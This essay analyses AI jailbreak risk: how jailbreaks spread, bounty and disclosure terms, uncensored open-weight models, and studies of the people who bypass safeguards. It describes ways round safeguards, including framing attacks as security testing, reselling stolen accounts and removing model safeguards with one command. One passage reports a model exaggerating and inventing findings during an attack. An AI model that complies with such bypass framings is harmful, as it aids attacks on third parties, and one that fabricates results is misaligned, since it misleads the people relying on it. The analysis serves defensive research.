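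The likely cause is that many people now run similar tools on the same code. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of this in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. A group with unusual tools might still find flaws that others miss. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can rediscover known flaws, showed that spreading the same number of scans across different models recovered more flaws than repeating them with one model. The sets of flaws that each model missed overlapped only partly.

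### Whether jailbreaks behave like software flaws

A jailbreak probably stops working sooner than a software exploit. Vulnerability researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers changed the code, often without noticing the flaw. AI developers also change their systems often. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had altered its classifier guards repeatedly since the previous May, partly to make them cheaper to run. Such changes may disable a stored jailbreak by accident. Its owner can check only by sending the live system a request, which the developer might notice.

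A developer that runs its AI model on its own servers can also fix it for all users at once. In companies, a fix for software installed on users' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of those machines, according to a study that Lbath and colleagues cite. So when someone who means no harm reports a way around such a model's safeguards, the report does more good than a similar one about a browser would.

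It is harder to tell whether two people have found the same jailbreak than whether they have found the same software flaw. A flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code, and *HoF-Bench* gives credit only for identifying that exact mistake, but jailbreaks have no such boundaries. If one repair stops several overlapping methods, someone who keeps a jailbreak secret is more likely to lose it than a count of exact duplicates suggests. A narrow repair, however, may stop the reported version and leave a close variant working.

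A jailbreak may be more likely than an exploit to be discovered through use. None of RAND's interviewees believed they had lost an exploit because a customer used it, although they seldom knew what customers did with them. If they are right, owners of exploits have little reason to save them. A jailbreaker has more reason to hold back, because a developer can examine every request to a model it hosts, at least where the developer does so.

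These differences make the five-year half-life of software exploits a poor guide to how long jailbreaks last. Hoarding a jailbreak for years looks unlikely, but holding one back for several months is plausible, especially for a group with the money to find replacements.

### How much silence can prove

No one is known to have hoarded a jailbreak for a catastrophic attack. People who doubt the hidden-minority view add that its supporters can take any jailbreaks that turn up as evidence that skilled attackers exist, and a lack of jailbreaks as evidence that those attackers are hiding. Because the argument fits either result, it can't help estimate the risk.

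Software security offers a partial answer, because hoarding has happened there. The National Security Agency kept a stock of secret hacking tools, and outsiders learned what was in it when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from it. One of the leaked flaws made the WannaCry worm possible. Herr and colleagues noted that only one of five serious flaws in the leak had previously been seen in attacks and fixed, but they warned against reading much into so small a sample.

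A lack of known cases is some evidence against hidden attackers, and its strength depends on how likely each attacker is to be exposed. Suppose each has a 1% chance of exposure in a year. With 50 such attackers, a year without a single known case would happen about 60% of the time. With 500, it would happen less than 1% of the time. A year without cases would count strongly against hundreds of hidden attackers but hardly at all against dozens. If the chance of exposure were 10%, it would be fairly strong evidence against even 30. Anyone who argues that hidden attackers carry the risk should have to say how many there are and how well they hide. A developer that cites the lack of known cases should likewise have to say how many attackers it would have caught.

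The clearest evidence for a hidden, skilled minority would be a universal jailbreak, found on a seized computer or in a leak, that had worked for months without anyone reporting it. A developer might also search old conversations with a better classifier and find successful bypasses that no bounty hunter had submitted. Anthropic planned to keep data for 30 days, which would be too short for this search if attackers wait four months between testing a method and using it. A burst of strong new jailbreaks just after the release of a more capable model would fit the timing calculation, but new interest from hobbyists could also explain it. Records of the same accounts quietly testing those methods months earlier would distinguish between the two explanations.

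The case would be considerably weaker if the tools that investigators seized from misusers contained only jailbreaks that developers already knew, or if independent teams found mostly the same jailbreaks. Developers could use the overlap between teams to estimate how many jailbreaks exist, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If bounty hunters and a government team each found ten jailbreaks and five were the same, the estimated total would be 20, with 5 still unknown. If only one was the same, the estimate would be 100, with 81 still unknown. Such estimates tend to be too low because some jailbreaks are easier to find than others. Both teams would also be working for the defence, so if misusers look in different places, as attackers on browsers seem to, the true number would be higher still.

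## The case that sharing makes the finder's intent secondary

If jailbreaks spread easily to people who couldn't find them on their own, a harmless person who publishes one may add more risk than a malicious person who keeps one private. In the invented example where 50 of 1,000 misusers could bypass safeguards by themselves, a published method that reached one in ten of the others would let 95 more of them do so.

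Clymer and colleagues accept this point in their example of a developer's safety argument. They write that once a model is public, many more people can look for ways past its safeguards. These people may not misuse the model themselves, but they may share what they find, including universal jailbreaks, and the risk would rise a lot if novices used those jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing after release, and to let its red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the dark web, as a novice could.

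The argument holds only if a method works for someone who doesn't understand it and reaches that person before the developer fixes the weakness. Both conditions depend on how people share the method.

### Public and private sharing

A finder can post a jailbreak on a public site, share it in a closed chat group, sell it, or teach other people to do the same. A public post reaches the most people, but the developer's staff can read it too. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 misusers read a public post and the developer fixes the weakness after three days, while another jailbreak circulates among 20 misusers in a closed group and lasts 100 days. All 20 people in the closed group would have time to finish a project that needs eight weeks of help, but none of the 200 would. If the misuse were a fraud that takes an afternoon, ten times as many people could commit it using the public post.

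The finder's intent still matters somewhat, because people who mean no harm mostly share what they find in ways that alert the developer, while people with criminal plans have reason to avoid doing so. The argument that sharing outweighs intent is strongest for harms that can be done quickly and for methods that keep working long after they become public.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

Many shared jailbreaks kept working during ChatGPT's first year. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the labels users had given them.

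Of the 803 accounts that had shared jailbreaks, 79% had done so only once, which suggested to Shen and colleagues that most were amateurs. Another 28 accounts, about 3% of the total, shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They shared nine prompts each on average, which made up as much as 18% of the prompts. The most prolific account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days.

Far more people read jailbreaks than posted them. Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks from 183 of the about 13,500 members of one forum devoted to the subject. They did not measure how many of the other members used what they read, or for what. They called all 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks "adversarial", but sharing a jailbreak is not good evidence of wanting to do harm with it.

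Most jailbreaks did not spread far. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 clusters of similar wording, which they called "communities". About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small clusters in two places over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared each of the 11 largest in seven places over 208 days, perhaps because those prompts worked better.

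New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and took another 23 days on average to reach websites. One cluster of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, possibly because people sharing them had asked others to keep them off public platforms to avoid detection.

Five of the prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. For most of a year, anyone who could copy and paste could bypass the safeguards as well as the finder could. But the test questions covered 13 forbidden categories that included legal advice and political lobbying, so these success rates don't reliably predict success on requests about weapons. Safeguards have also changed a great deal since.

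### Paid services

When access is sold, buyers don't even need to choose a prompt. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network the company calls Storm-2139. Its members gathered customers' login credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services. They then altered what the services would do and resold the access with detailed instructions.

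Microsoft sorted the members into creators, providers and users. Creators built the tools, and providers adapted and supplied them, often at several prices. Users mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities, and needed little more than money and the ability to follow instructions.

This case is good evidence that people can turn access that bypasses safeguards into a product. It is weaker evidence about people who find bypasses without meaning harm, because the creators were building tools for an illegal business. An abusive image also needs only one successful output to do harm, so the case is a poor guide to projects that need weeks of detailed help.

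Anthropic argues that each new buyer is another chance for a jailbreak seller to be exposed, which fits Microsoft's case against the network fairly well. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website the network depended on. Members began to blame one another, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. The sender of one email described a service with more than 3,500 users, but was making accusations and may have exaggerated. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

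Advertisements on criminal forums are much harder to interpret. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, a June 2026 report by the security company ZeroFox, describes several. A seller on the messaging service Telegram claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model. A Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have got past some of Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release, and gave away the files.

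ZeroFox reported no tests of these claims. A buyer who receives a useless prompt can hardly go to the police, so sellers of fakes run little risk. Even a true claim might mean only that the prompt produced a single answer on a minor topic. Such advertisements give investigators leads and are reasonable evidence that sellers expect demand, but not that anyone has a working universal jailbreak.

If a jailbreak on sale is real, a developer can buy it as easily as a misuser can. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers should buy any black-market jailbreak priced below what a novice might spend, which is $30,000 by their definition of a novice. This could work well for cheap jailbreaks on open sale, although a reliable buyer would also give people a reason to find more.

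### Direct teaching

The clearest reports of misusers teaching one another concern Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) writes that former members she interviewed in 2025 and 2026 said they had begun using AI years earlier. She had published her full study at the University of Cambridge in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 former members, who described AI use in both main factions.

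Former members of one faction said that foreign operatives visited its camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. The trainers supplied laptops and showed commanders how to write requests to AI systems and get past refusals. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. When a system refused to answer, trained users could ask the trainers for more help. If a company blocked an account, the users moved to another. *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, adds that the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people.

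Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to the teams, who sent answers back down. This arrangement weakens any estimate that counts skilled individuals. If a faction had 2,000 members (an invented figure) and 20 of them could bypass safeguards, P(S | M) within the faction would be only 1%, but the whole faction could use the answers.

Teaching also lasts longer than a published prompt, because a person who has learned how to deal with refusals in general may still succeed after the developer fixes one weakness. Teaching raises P(S | M) itself because it gives misusers bypass skill, whereas a published jailbreak lets them do without it.

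As HSToday makes clear, the evidence has limits. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Her interviewees had left the group and were recalling events that, according to ASIS, mostly took place in 2024. She infers from how Islamic State spreads technical skills that similar training has probably reached its other affiliates. It is also unclear where the trainers learned their methods. If they copied them from hobbyists' posts, then finders who meant no harm helped terrorists. If the trainers worked the methods out themselves, the case better fits the hidden-minority view.

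AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved a lot since 2024. But Juelich notes that on 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

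These results mostly concern conventional attacks such as bombings, while developers reserve their strongest safeguards for biological and chemical weapons, so there may not be much bypass skill to teach for conventional attacks. Some of Juelich's interviewees said they were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the AI use they described was for conventional attacks.

### What slows the spread

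Patches are the main obstacle to using a public jailbreak. After an OpenAI update in November 2023, 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. But some of those prompts had already worked for months, and close variants of the most effective ones still succeeded up to 86% of the time.

A fix by one company also doesn't protect other companies' models. Most of the jailbreaks in 2023 were for ChatGPT, but the best of them succeeded 91% to 97% of the time on four models from other developers.

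Poor quality also slows the spread of jailbreak prompts. Comments under the posts that Shen and colleagues studied often discussed whether the prompt worked. Even a prompt that works may make the model's answers worse, as often happened in Anthropic's public challenge.

Classifier guards have probably made the biggest difference since 2023. Shen and colleagues tested three filters available then, and the best cut the jailbreak success rate by only nine percentage points. By contrast, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for its guards in the nine months to February 2026.

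Other companies' models may be less well protected. In the August 2026 AI Frontiers article, one of the two writers cites his own research, which found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple methods that were already public. This makes it harder to judge what is safe to publish, because a method that is nearly useless by itself may work when combined with others.

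A misuser who gets a working universal jailbreak still has to do the rest of the project. In a simulation that Clymer and colleagues ran with example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after such a jailbreak appeared.

### The dispute over disclosure

Developers can also slow the spread of jailbreaks by paying finders and requiring them to keep their findings secret. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons forbids participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without ...". Under OpenAI's equivalent, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement).

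Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, have both dealt with developers over jailbreaks. They criticised these terms in AI Frontiers, partly because the terms keep information from people who need it. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the terms leave it unclear whether a finder who reports it to one company may warn the others. Governments and the public can't see how many serious jailbreaks there are or how quickly companies fix them. The companies also grade the reports themselves and have an interest in grading them low.

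People who find jailbreaks in models from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic have difficulty finding anyone to tell. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers that people use the feedback buttons in its products. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. In 2023 Shen and colleagues notified five organisations and had heard back from one by the time they submitted their paper.

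Strict terms may encourage the sharing they are meant to prevent, because they bind only people who sign them. A finder who is rejected by the programme or refuses to sign can stay quiet or post the jailbreak publicly, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many choose to post. They also quote someone who was interested in an OpenAI bounty but thought the agreement was a lot to ask. It is not known how many capable people stay away for this reason.

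The case for secrecy is that misusers could use a published jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer fixes the weakness, and they would still have that information afterward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They would let finders describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the weakness or a set period has passed. A defender of the current terms could reply that fixes are often narrow, so a skilled reader might learn where to look even from a general description.

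Neither side wants working methods made public, but they disagree about whom else a finder may tell and when. The case for letting finders warn other affected developers seems strong on either view, because they can fix the weakness and have little reason to leak it.

Anthropic already allows this for cybersecurity. After a dispute with the US government over Fable 5, it opened a channel for anyone to report a cybersecurity jailbreak for that model without signing an agreement. Finders aren't paid, but they may tell other affected companies, and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with the biological programme to outside pressure. It may also be partly due to the type of harm, because people can fix a software flaw after a leak but can't make a pathogen recipe harmless again.

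In the long run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected company at once and help finders publish after a delay. CERT/CC, a US centre, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released a tool that sends it reports about AI systems. A clearinghouse would have to guard its files closely because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models, and such collections can be stolen, as the National Security Agency's hacking tools were.

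### Routes that need no bypass skill

Misusers can also avoid the safeguards of the leading closed models by using an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can't see what they do with it or fix their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safeguards on such models are much easier to remove, although many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them. But they don't need the skill if they can download a copy that someone else has altered.

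*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identified 11,598 such copies among more than 700,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face. The number of new copies rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged about 15,500 downloads each, or roughly 180 million in total, although these counts include repeat and automated downloads.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates the people who alter models from those who distribute them. It covers January 2024 to March 2026 and lists 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts altered models, but three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those three has since disappeared from the site. Removing an account has less effect than these figures suggest, because copies also exist under other accounts and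 on other sites.

The same data show unusually directly what happens when a task stops requiring skill. Until late 2025, altering a model took a working knowledge of its internals. Then a free tool reduced the job to one command. Output rose from about 89 altered models a month to about 338, and the number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounted for only 54% of new models in early 2026, so output by other means must also have risen, to very roughly 155 a month. Even so, the tool seems to have had a large effect.

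More altered models did not lead directly to more use. 10a Labs also counted software projects built on them, which rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. That growth sped up in mid-2025, before the new tool existed and at about the time altered models became much easier to download and run. This supports the view that ease of access matters more than how many people can alter a model themselves. Of the 1,643 projects, 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

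How much these models add to the worst risks depends on their abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. But many altered models are far weaker, and about 41% are small enough to run on a laptop.

Open models lag behind closed ones by several months, which limits what a shared jailbreak can add. If an open model will offer the same help in six months, a jailbreak for a closed model gives a misuser at most a six-month head start, and less if the developer fixes the flaw. A patient misuser might do better to wait for the open model. Sharing therefore does the most harm when the jailbreak unlocks abilities that only the newest closed models have and lasts long enough for someone to use them.

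People can also buy access to closed models through someone else's account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking tools that anyone can get, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to AI companies' systems. The attacks targeted no new weaknesses, and the centre said the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

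A resold account defeats identity checks and bans, because the misuser can buy another when the company closes the first. It does not by itself remove a model's refusals or switch off its classifier guards, but someone who keeps getting new accounts can keep trying until a method works. Models may do some of that searching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious people may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

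## What is known about the people who bypass safeguards

Researchers have used two main methods to study the people who get past safeguards. Some have asked people who do it openly why they do it, and others have examined accounts that developers banned for misuse.

### People who do it openly

The most detailed interviews date from the first weeks of ChatGPT. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people about getting language models to produce things their makers didn't want (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The 28 included research scientists, software engineers, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

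Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many were also worried about the technology, and one wanted people to understand that the head of OpenAI did not have his models under control. Some enjoyed the attention, including one whose post had reached 100,000 people. A few had professional reasons, and one said he just wanted to be hired to do this. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, far less than the 50 hours that successful participants needed in Anthropic's later challenge.

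All 28 participants said they had no interest in doing harm or breaking the law, but Inie and colleagues acknowledged that people would be unlikely to tell them about illegal activity. Because they were studying people who share jailbreaks openly, the study excluded anyone keeping a jailbreak for a crime. They also ended up defining the activity as non-malicious. The finding that participants were harmless therefore partly reflects who qualified. Asking hobbyists to suggest other participants probably added to this bias, since people tend to know others like themselves. Even if the 28 had been randomly sampled and entirely honest, finding no misusers among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 10%.

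Other studies have found motives that the interviews missed. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play with chatbots, examined Reddit posts in which users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. Some of them asked one another for ways around the filters. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) drew on interviews with people who research red teaming. A common reason for taking it up was seeing users post conversations in which they had got past a model's safeguards. These researchers wanted to fix weaknesses, but they could end up with the same skill as users who wanted a more explicit story.

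### Ordinary users

Trying to get past a refusal is common. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that screened 3,270 UK adults and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28% of those who answered the relevant question had deliberately tried to get something the chatbot had refused to give. Among those who had ever met a refusal, about two-thirds had done so.

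People who had tried to bypass a chatbot's safeguards could choose more than one motive, and roughly half chose each of these three: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and seeking specific information. One person had been writing a book with a gory scene. The question covered both failed and successful attempts, so it did not measure bypass skill. The list of motives didn't include harm, and "seeking specific information" could apply to a worried parent or to someone planning a poisoning.

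People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried to bypass safeguards, but self-rated knowledge no longer predicted this once Grosse and Ebert took other characteristics into account. Motives did not differ significantly with self-rated knowledge. This is some evidence about skill and motive in a general population, but not much about misusers, because a sample of 906 would contain only about one malicious user if the rate were one in 1,000, as in the invented example at the start.

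Transcripts don't rely on people's own accounts, but they are hard to interpret. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, assembled 2.2 million conversations from public chatbots, a site for sharing chats and red-teaming events at a hacker conference. They classed about 110,000 as jailbreak attempts because software rated the user's messages as toxic. In about a third of those, the model's reply was toxic too. They then compared around 104,000 conversations of all kinds on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability, and found that the jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than ordinary chats.

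This suggests that people often got past the safeguards of the time without elaborate wording. That fits a user study by Yu and colleagues, summarised by Inie and colleagues, in which 92 participants tried to jailbreak models. People with no special training could do so effectively, though those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking did somewhat better. But a simple prompt can take hours to find. A toxicity score also mostly detects offensive language, so a polite request for help with a weapon would probably count as an ordinary chat. Creo and colleagues left intent out of their definition because it is difficult to measure reliably in such data.

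The mix of people who bypass safeguards has probably changed since these studies, so the enthusiasts of late 2022 are a poor guide to who does it now. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks online threats, told the news site IT Brew that jailbreaking was once a niche interest but now spans several platforms and has its own division of labour (*Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*). In July 2026, Mascellino reported that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models (*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*).

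### Accounts banned for hacking

The largest study of known misusers covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about what their users had done. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The median account used 16 techniques, and Guru and colleagues thought that five years earlier this might have pointed to a well-resourced operation.

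Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: what is known about the person as a threat, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. An account can therefore score fairly high even if one component is missing. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces working attack code while experimenting. Multiplying the components would give that person a score of zero for lack of intent, but adding them keeps the case visible. This makes sense for a security team deciding what to look at first, but it means the score does not measure malice.

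Technical sophistication is part of the risk score, so Guru and colleagues removed it from the score before measuring its correlation with the other components. The correlation was 0.28, so sophistication accounted for only about 8% of the variation in those components. Removing it hardly changed the ranking of accounts, and the top six stayed in the same order. The number of techniques correlated about as weakly with risk, at 0.27. What the user was doing was a better guide to risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

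If people with little hacking skill can get nearly as much dangerous help from a model as experts can, developers who rely on misusers being unskilled have little protection. But sophistication here means hacking skill, so we can't infer anything about bypass skill from the correlation of 0.28.

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues found more people with low or moderate skill using models during live attacks, and concluded that misusers were moving towards riskier activities without needing more skill. They acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Better models may have contributed too, since the score partly depends on how much of the work the model does. The same person making the same kind of request could have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025 because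 the newer model did more.

### What banned accounts leave out

Testing whether skill goes with harmful intent requires comparing people who have that intent with people who don't. Guru and colleagues had data only on accounts banned for misuse, so even with a perfect measure of skill they could not have learned how misusers differ from everyone else.

The accounts can't safely be used to estimate P(S | M), the share of misusers who are skilled, either. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 misusers are skilled, a share of 10%. If a developer catches half of the unskilled misusers and a tenth of the skilled ones, it will ban 450 unskilled people and 10 skilled ones, so about 2% of those banned will be skilled. If it instead catches half of the skilled misusers and a tenth of the unskilled ones, because ambitious attacks attract more attention, it will ban 50 skilled people and 90 unskilled ones, and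 the skilled share will be about 36%. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows which case is closer to the truth. Choosing only accounts with plenty of detail could also push the figure in either direction.

Selection can also distort a correlation among the banned accounts. Suppose 400 accounts are split equally between skilled and unskilled users, and serious and minor harm are equally common in both groups, so skill and harm are uncorrelated. A developer might ban every account that is either skilled or seriously harmful and miss the 100 that are neither. Among the 300 banned accounts, all of the unskilled users but only half of the skilled ones are seriously harmful. Missing those 100 accounts changes the correlation from zero to −0.5. If a milder version of this selection affected the 832 accounts, the true correlation between sophistication and risk among misusers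 is stronger than 0.28.

Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor, but Anthropic has since described a group with nine accounts and a reseller that shared one account among more than a dozen unrelated customers. A shared account could look like one skilled actor because it combines several people's activities, and an operation split across many accounts could look like many beginners.

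### People with both skill and hostile intent

Some people who misuse AI can get past its safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. In September 2025 Anthropic found the group using Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model carry out programming tasks by itself, to attack about 30 organisations, a handful of them successfully. The operators got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

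Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the important steps. The group mostly used freely available hacking tools, and its own programming went into connecting them to Claude. It still needed someone who knew enough to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work. Anthropic called the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated. In the study of banned accounts, it had the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts rated low-risk.

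GTG-1002 shows that skilled misusers exist, but we can't tell from one group how common they are. The case also shows that getting past a model's refusals and staying hidden are different abilities. The operators got past the refusals but were detected because their attack was so persistent.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report has more examples of people with both skill and hostile intent. One operation, consistent with public reporting on the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A Chinese-speaking espionage group included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at one security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Such a student's background would look much like that of the people who enter bug bounties.

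One of the report's criminals, an attacker linked to the data-theft and extortion collective ShinyHunters, may have belonged to both groups. He claimed that two companies he had broken into and extorted had also paid him legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000. Those bounties were for ordinary security flaws, and he may have been boasting. Still, a bounty programme would have recorded him as a helpful researcher, which is a good reason not to treat participation as proof of harmlessness.

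At the other end of the range, one French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. From cases like this, Anthropic concluded that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". An elaborate attack used to suggest a state or an experienced gang, but now it could come from one person with a good model. This makes skill harder to study, because observers can no longer infer what an attacker knows from what the attack achieved. Hacking skill may also matter less to misusers, so preventing harm would depend more on safeguards.

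Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they show the range of misusers but not how common each type is. All of the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on the more heavily protected Fable and Mythos models. The extra protection may work, skilled misusers may have preferred an easier target, or Anthropic may have missed some of them.

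### Reading intent from use

Researchers can test skill, at least in principle, but intent is harder to test. For example, the five biology cases in the September report involved scientists working on viruses, venoms and toxins in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic considered the work potentially dangerous but did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

In one case, a customer of an account reseller used Claude to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The two cases about venoms and toxins also went largely unblocked. In one, the researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but the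 data covered molecules that paralyse as well as those that relieve pain.

Secrecy seems like a better clue to intent, but it is ambiguous too. All of these scientists had a reason to hide their location, because Anthropic would have blocked them even if their research was innocent. A researcher in the second toxin case told Claude to keep the names of the substances vague in progress reports, which is more suspicious. The researcher might have been working on a weapons programme, protecting a commercial secret or following an employer's rules.

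The person who evades the safeguards may not be the one whose intentions matter most. In the first case, virologists used a platform whose developer, to keep paying customers happy, had arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. The virologists needed no bypass skill, and their purpose was unclear. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator was back within days.

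Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of them had answered an interviewer's questions honestly, the interviewer would have recorded a harmless person with valuable skills.

Anthropic also observes that obvious malice often indicates a less sophisticated user, since a more careful one would hide it. This is plausible. If skilled misusers do hide their intentions better, analysts will mislabel more of them as harmless. Datasets that rely on visible intent will then make skilled people look more benign than they are, and could show a negative correlation between skill and malice where none exists.

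Reviewing more of a person's activity helps only up to a point. One group in the report was building software for armed drones that could select and attack targets, including people, without a human decision. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who picked one at random would probably have cleared it. In a separate search covering 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes that check the person and the institution, although a trusted user can still have bad intentions.

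### How to measure the link

The main studies each lack something that an estimate of P(S | M) needs:

| Study | Sample | Measure of skill | Measure of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | 28 people who jailbreak openly | None; chosen for their visible activity | Their own account |
| Grosse and Ebert | 906 regular chatbot users | Self-rated knowledge | Their own account, with no option for harm |
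| Creo and colleagues | 2.2 million conversations | Complexity of the text | None |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts | Assessed hacking skill | Part of a wider risk score |

Researchers could test a large random sample of people for bypass skill and ask about their intentions, though they would struggle to find enough misusers. Participants could try to get a harmless secret out of a model protected by the same kind of safeguards as a real one. Among 100 misusers, a researcher would expect one skilled person if 1% of misusers are skilled and five if 5% are, which is just about enough to tell the two rates apart. If one person in 1,000 is a misuser, finding 100 would take about 100,000 participants, and every misuser would have to admit their intentions.

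Some survey methods encourage honesty but make the results much less precise. In one, each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" incriminates nobody. If one person in 1,000 is malicious, 50.05% of answers will be "yes", compared with 50% if nobody is. Telling those figures apart would take about four million people, even without measuring skill.

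Personality is easier to survey than criminal plans. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a review of research on traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, cites two studies of cheating with AI. Both found that people who scored higher for narcissism and psychopathy were more inclined to cheat this way, though the associations were modest. A researcher could fairly cheaply give people a similar questionnaire and the test of bypass skill, to see whether callous people are better or worse than others at bypassing safeguards. But callousness would be limited evidence of intent to cause serious harm, since many callous people never hurt anyone and cheating on an essay is very different from terrorism.

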